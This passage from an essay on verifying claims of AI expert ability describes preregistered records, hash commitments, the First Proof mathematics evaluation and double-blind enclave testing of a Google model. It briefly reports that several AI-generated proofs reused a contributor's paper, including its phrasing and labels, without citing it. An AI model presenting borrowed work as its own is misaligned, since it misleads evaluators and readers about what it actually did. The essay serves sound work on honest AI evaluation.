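For AI, the scheme must also account for who chose the problems and which indicators are absent. Independent evidence can still mislead if the developer chose which problems to present, since anyone can search old journals for questions with an impressive history. Karshtedt also observes that nearly all the later evidence courts recognize favors the patent's owner, and that some commentators would let commercial failure count against an invention. AI developers' announcements are just as one-sided. In the earlier example, where an indicator's presence has a likelihood ratio of 5, its absence has a ratio of 0.5/0.9, which lowers a probability of 10 percent to about 6 percent. Absences can only have this effect if someone records them.

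### A record for an AI contribution

A developer could prevent most of these problems by keeping a record from the start:

1. Choose the problems, and define success, before the system begins work.
2. Ask experts how likely the system is to succeed, and log all of their answers.
3. Count every attempt, including those that crash or run out of time.
4. Disclose what people contributed, such as hints, a reformulated problem or the choice between two drafts.
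5. Disclose the computing power, for the failures as well as the successes.
6. Search the literature for earlier solutions and close relatives.
7. Have independent evaluators run the system and judge its work.

Developers can commit to a list without revealing it by publishing a "hash", a short code computed from the list. Anyone who later sees the list can recompute the code and confirm that the list has not changed. But a developer could publish codes for a hundred lists and reveal only the most flattering list, so an outside organization should keep a register of the codes.

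A mathematics project called First Proof came close to this standard in the spring of 2026. Its organizers collected ten problems that mathematicians had solved in their own research but not yet published (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). Each contributor wrote down in advance what was new about the proof and how hard it had been to find, and agreed not to work for an AI company during the project. The organizers dropped two other candidate problems after preliminary tests with AI models turned up results in the literature that more or less settled them.

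They then ran four AI systems themselves, with a 24-hour limit and no human help once a run had begun. They committed to publishing the code, logs, costs and solutions. For grading, they replaced the systems' names with those of random animals, and two or three specialists refereed each of the 39 solutions. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a solution that was flawless or needed only minor revisions. One solution, to a problem about random processes, took a new approach that impressed the referees.

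The figure of seven combines the results of four systems, so it may exceed what any one of them achieved. The referees' reports also show why the literature search matters. Three systems solved a problem in discrete geometry by adapting the contributor's earlier paper on a similar problem. Several solutions reused that paper's phrasing and even the labels in its argument without citing it.

First Proof could not have shown that a system exceeded expert ability, because people had already solved all ten problems. Testing that would require unsolved problems, so the referees would have no human solution to help them. The organizers would also need experts' predictions about the AI systems, which differ from contributors' accounts of how hard they found their own problems. The rest of the design could stay the same.

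### Double-blind evaluation

First Proof could keep its problems out of the models' training data because nobody had published them. Reusing the questions is harder, because sending them to a developer's model exposes them to the developer, and asking for a copy of the model puts the developer's most valuable property at risk. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in the training data of about half of the 31 models it examined.

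*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced a way around this. Google DeepMind let two outside organizations test its model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on questions that Google could not see, without giving them access to the model's weights (the numbers that training produces). AVERI, a nonprofit evaluator, used unreleased questions from the benchmark organization MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own.

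The method relies on a secure enclave, a processor that encrypts everything in its memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The enclave produces a signed hash of the software it is running, which the developer and the evaluator both check before sending anything. The developer then uploads the model, and the evaluator uploads the questions. Each side reviews and approves the other's code, the enclave runs the test and releases the results, and the operators shut it down. According to Trask and colleagues, the encryption adds less than 5 percent to the computing cost. Most of the effort goes into legal agreements and code review.

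OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes an earlier trial, in 2024, that used only public material, so neither side risked exposing a secret. The 2026 pilot protected real secrets but still required some trust in Google. AVERI could not inspect all of the code that ran the model, because part of it was proprietary. The test also ran on Google's cloud, and Google's own service verified what the enclave was running.

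"Double-blind" means something different here than in medicine, where neither patients nor doctors know who received the drug. AVERI knew whose model it was testing, so the method doesn't guard against graders who favor or dislike a company. First Proof's animal names address that problem. An enclave also doesn't stop a developer from testing 27 versions of a model and announcing the best, unless the evaluator publishes every run. Both sets of questions tested whether the model would produce harmful content, not whether it could outperform experts.

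The technique would still be useful for testing a claim about expert ability. A group of mathematicians could test a company's unreleased model on their private problems every few months without revealing the problems. They would still have to choose good problems and report the results properly. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises this question about the access major AI companies have promised outside evaluators.

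### Cost and delay

However, such records are slow to produce and require a lot of expert time. First Proof took about three months from its announcement to its results, and thirty specialists met for two days to grade 39 solutions. At the same rate, having two referees for each of OpenAI's 722 October manuscripts would take about 1,100 days of expert work, and probably more, since First Proof limited solutions to twelve pages. OpenAI might replace the model several times before the referees finished.

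Evaluators can referee a random sample instead of every manuscript. If a tenth of the manuscripts contained a serious error, a sample of forty would have a 98 or 99 percent chance of including at least one. First Proof managed about forty in two days. The evaluators must draw the sample themselves, after the developer has finalized the full list.

Most of the other entries take little effort. Software can log attempts and computing power automatically, registering a list of problems takes minutes, and collecting expert predictions takes little time. The developer has to do these things as it goes along, because attempts that nobody counted are hard to reconstruct later.

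Urgent decisions seldom depend on the full record. A hospital considering an AI-designed drug during an epidemic needs to know whether the drug is safe and effective, but not whether chemists could have designed the same molecule. The record matters more to a regulator deciding whether human review is still an adequate safeguard. A three-month delay may be acceptable for that decision if the developer does not release a stronger system in the meantime.

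Concerns about competition are harder to address. A company may refuse to publish a complete list of its failed attempts because rivals could use it to learn which approaches to avoid. An independent evaluator could keep the list confidential and publish only the totals, which are enough to calculate a success rate.
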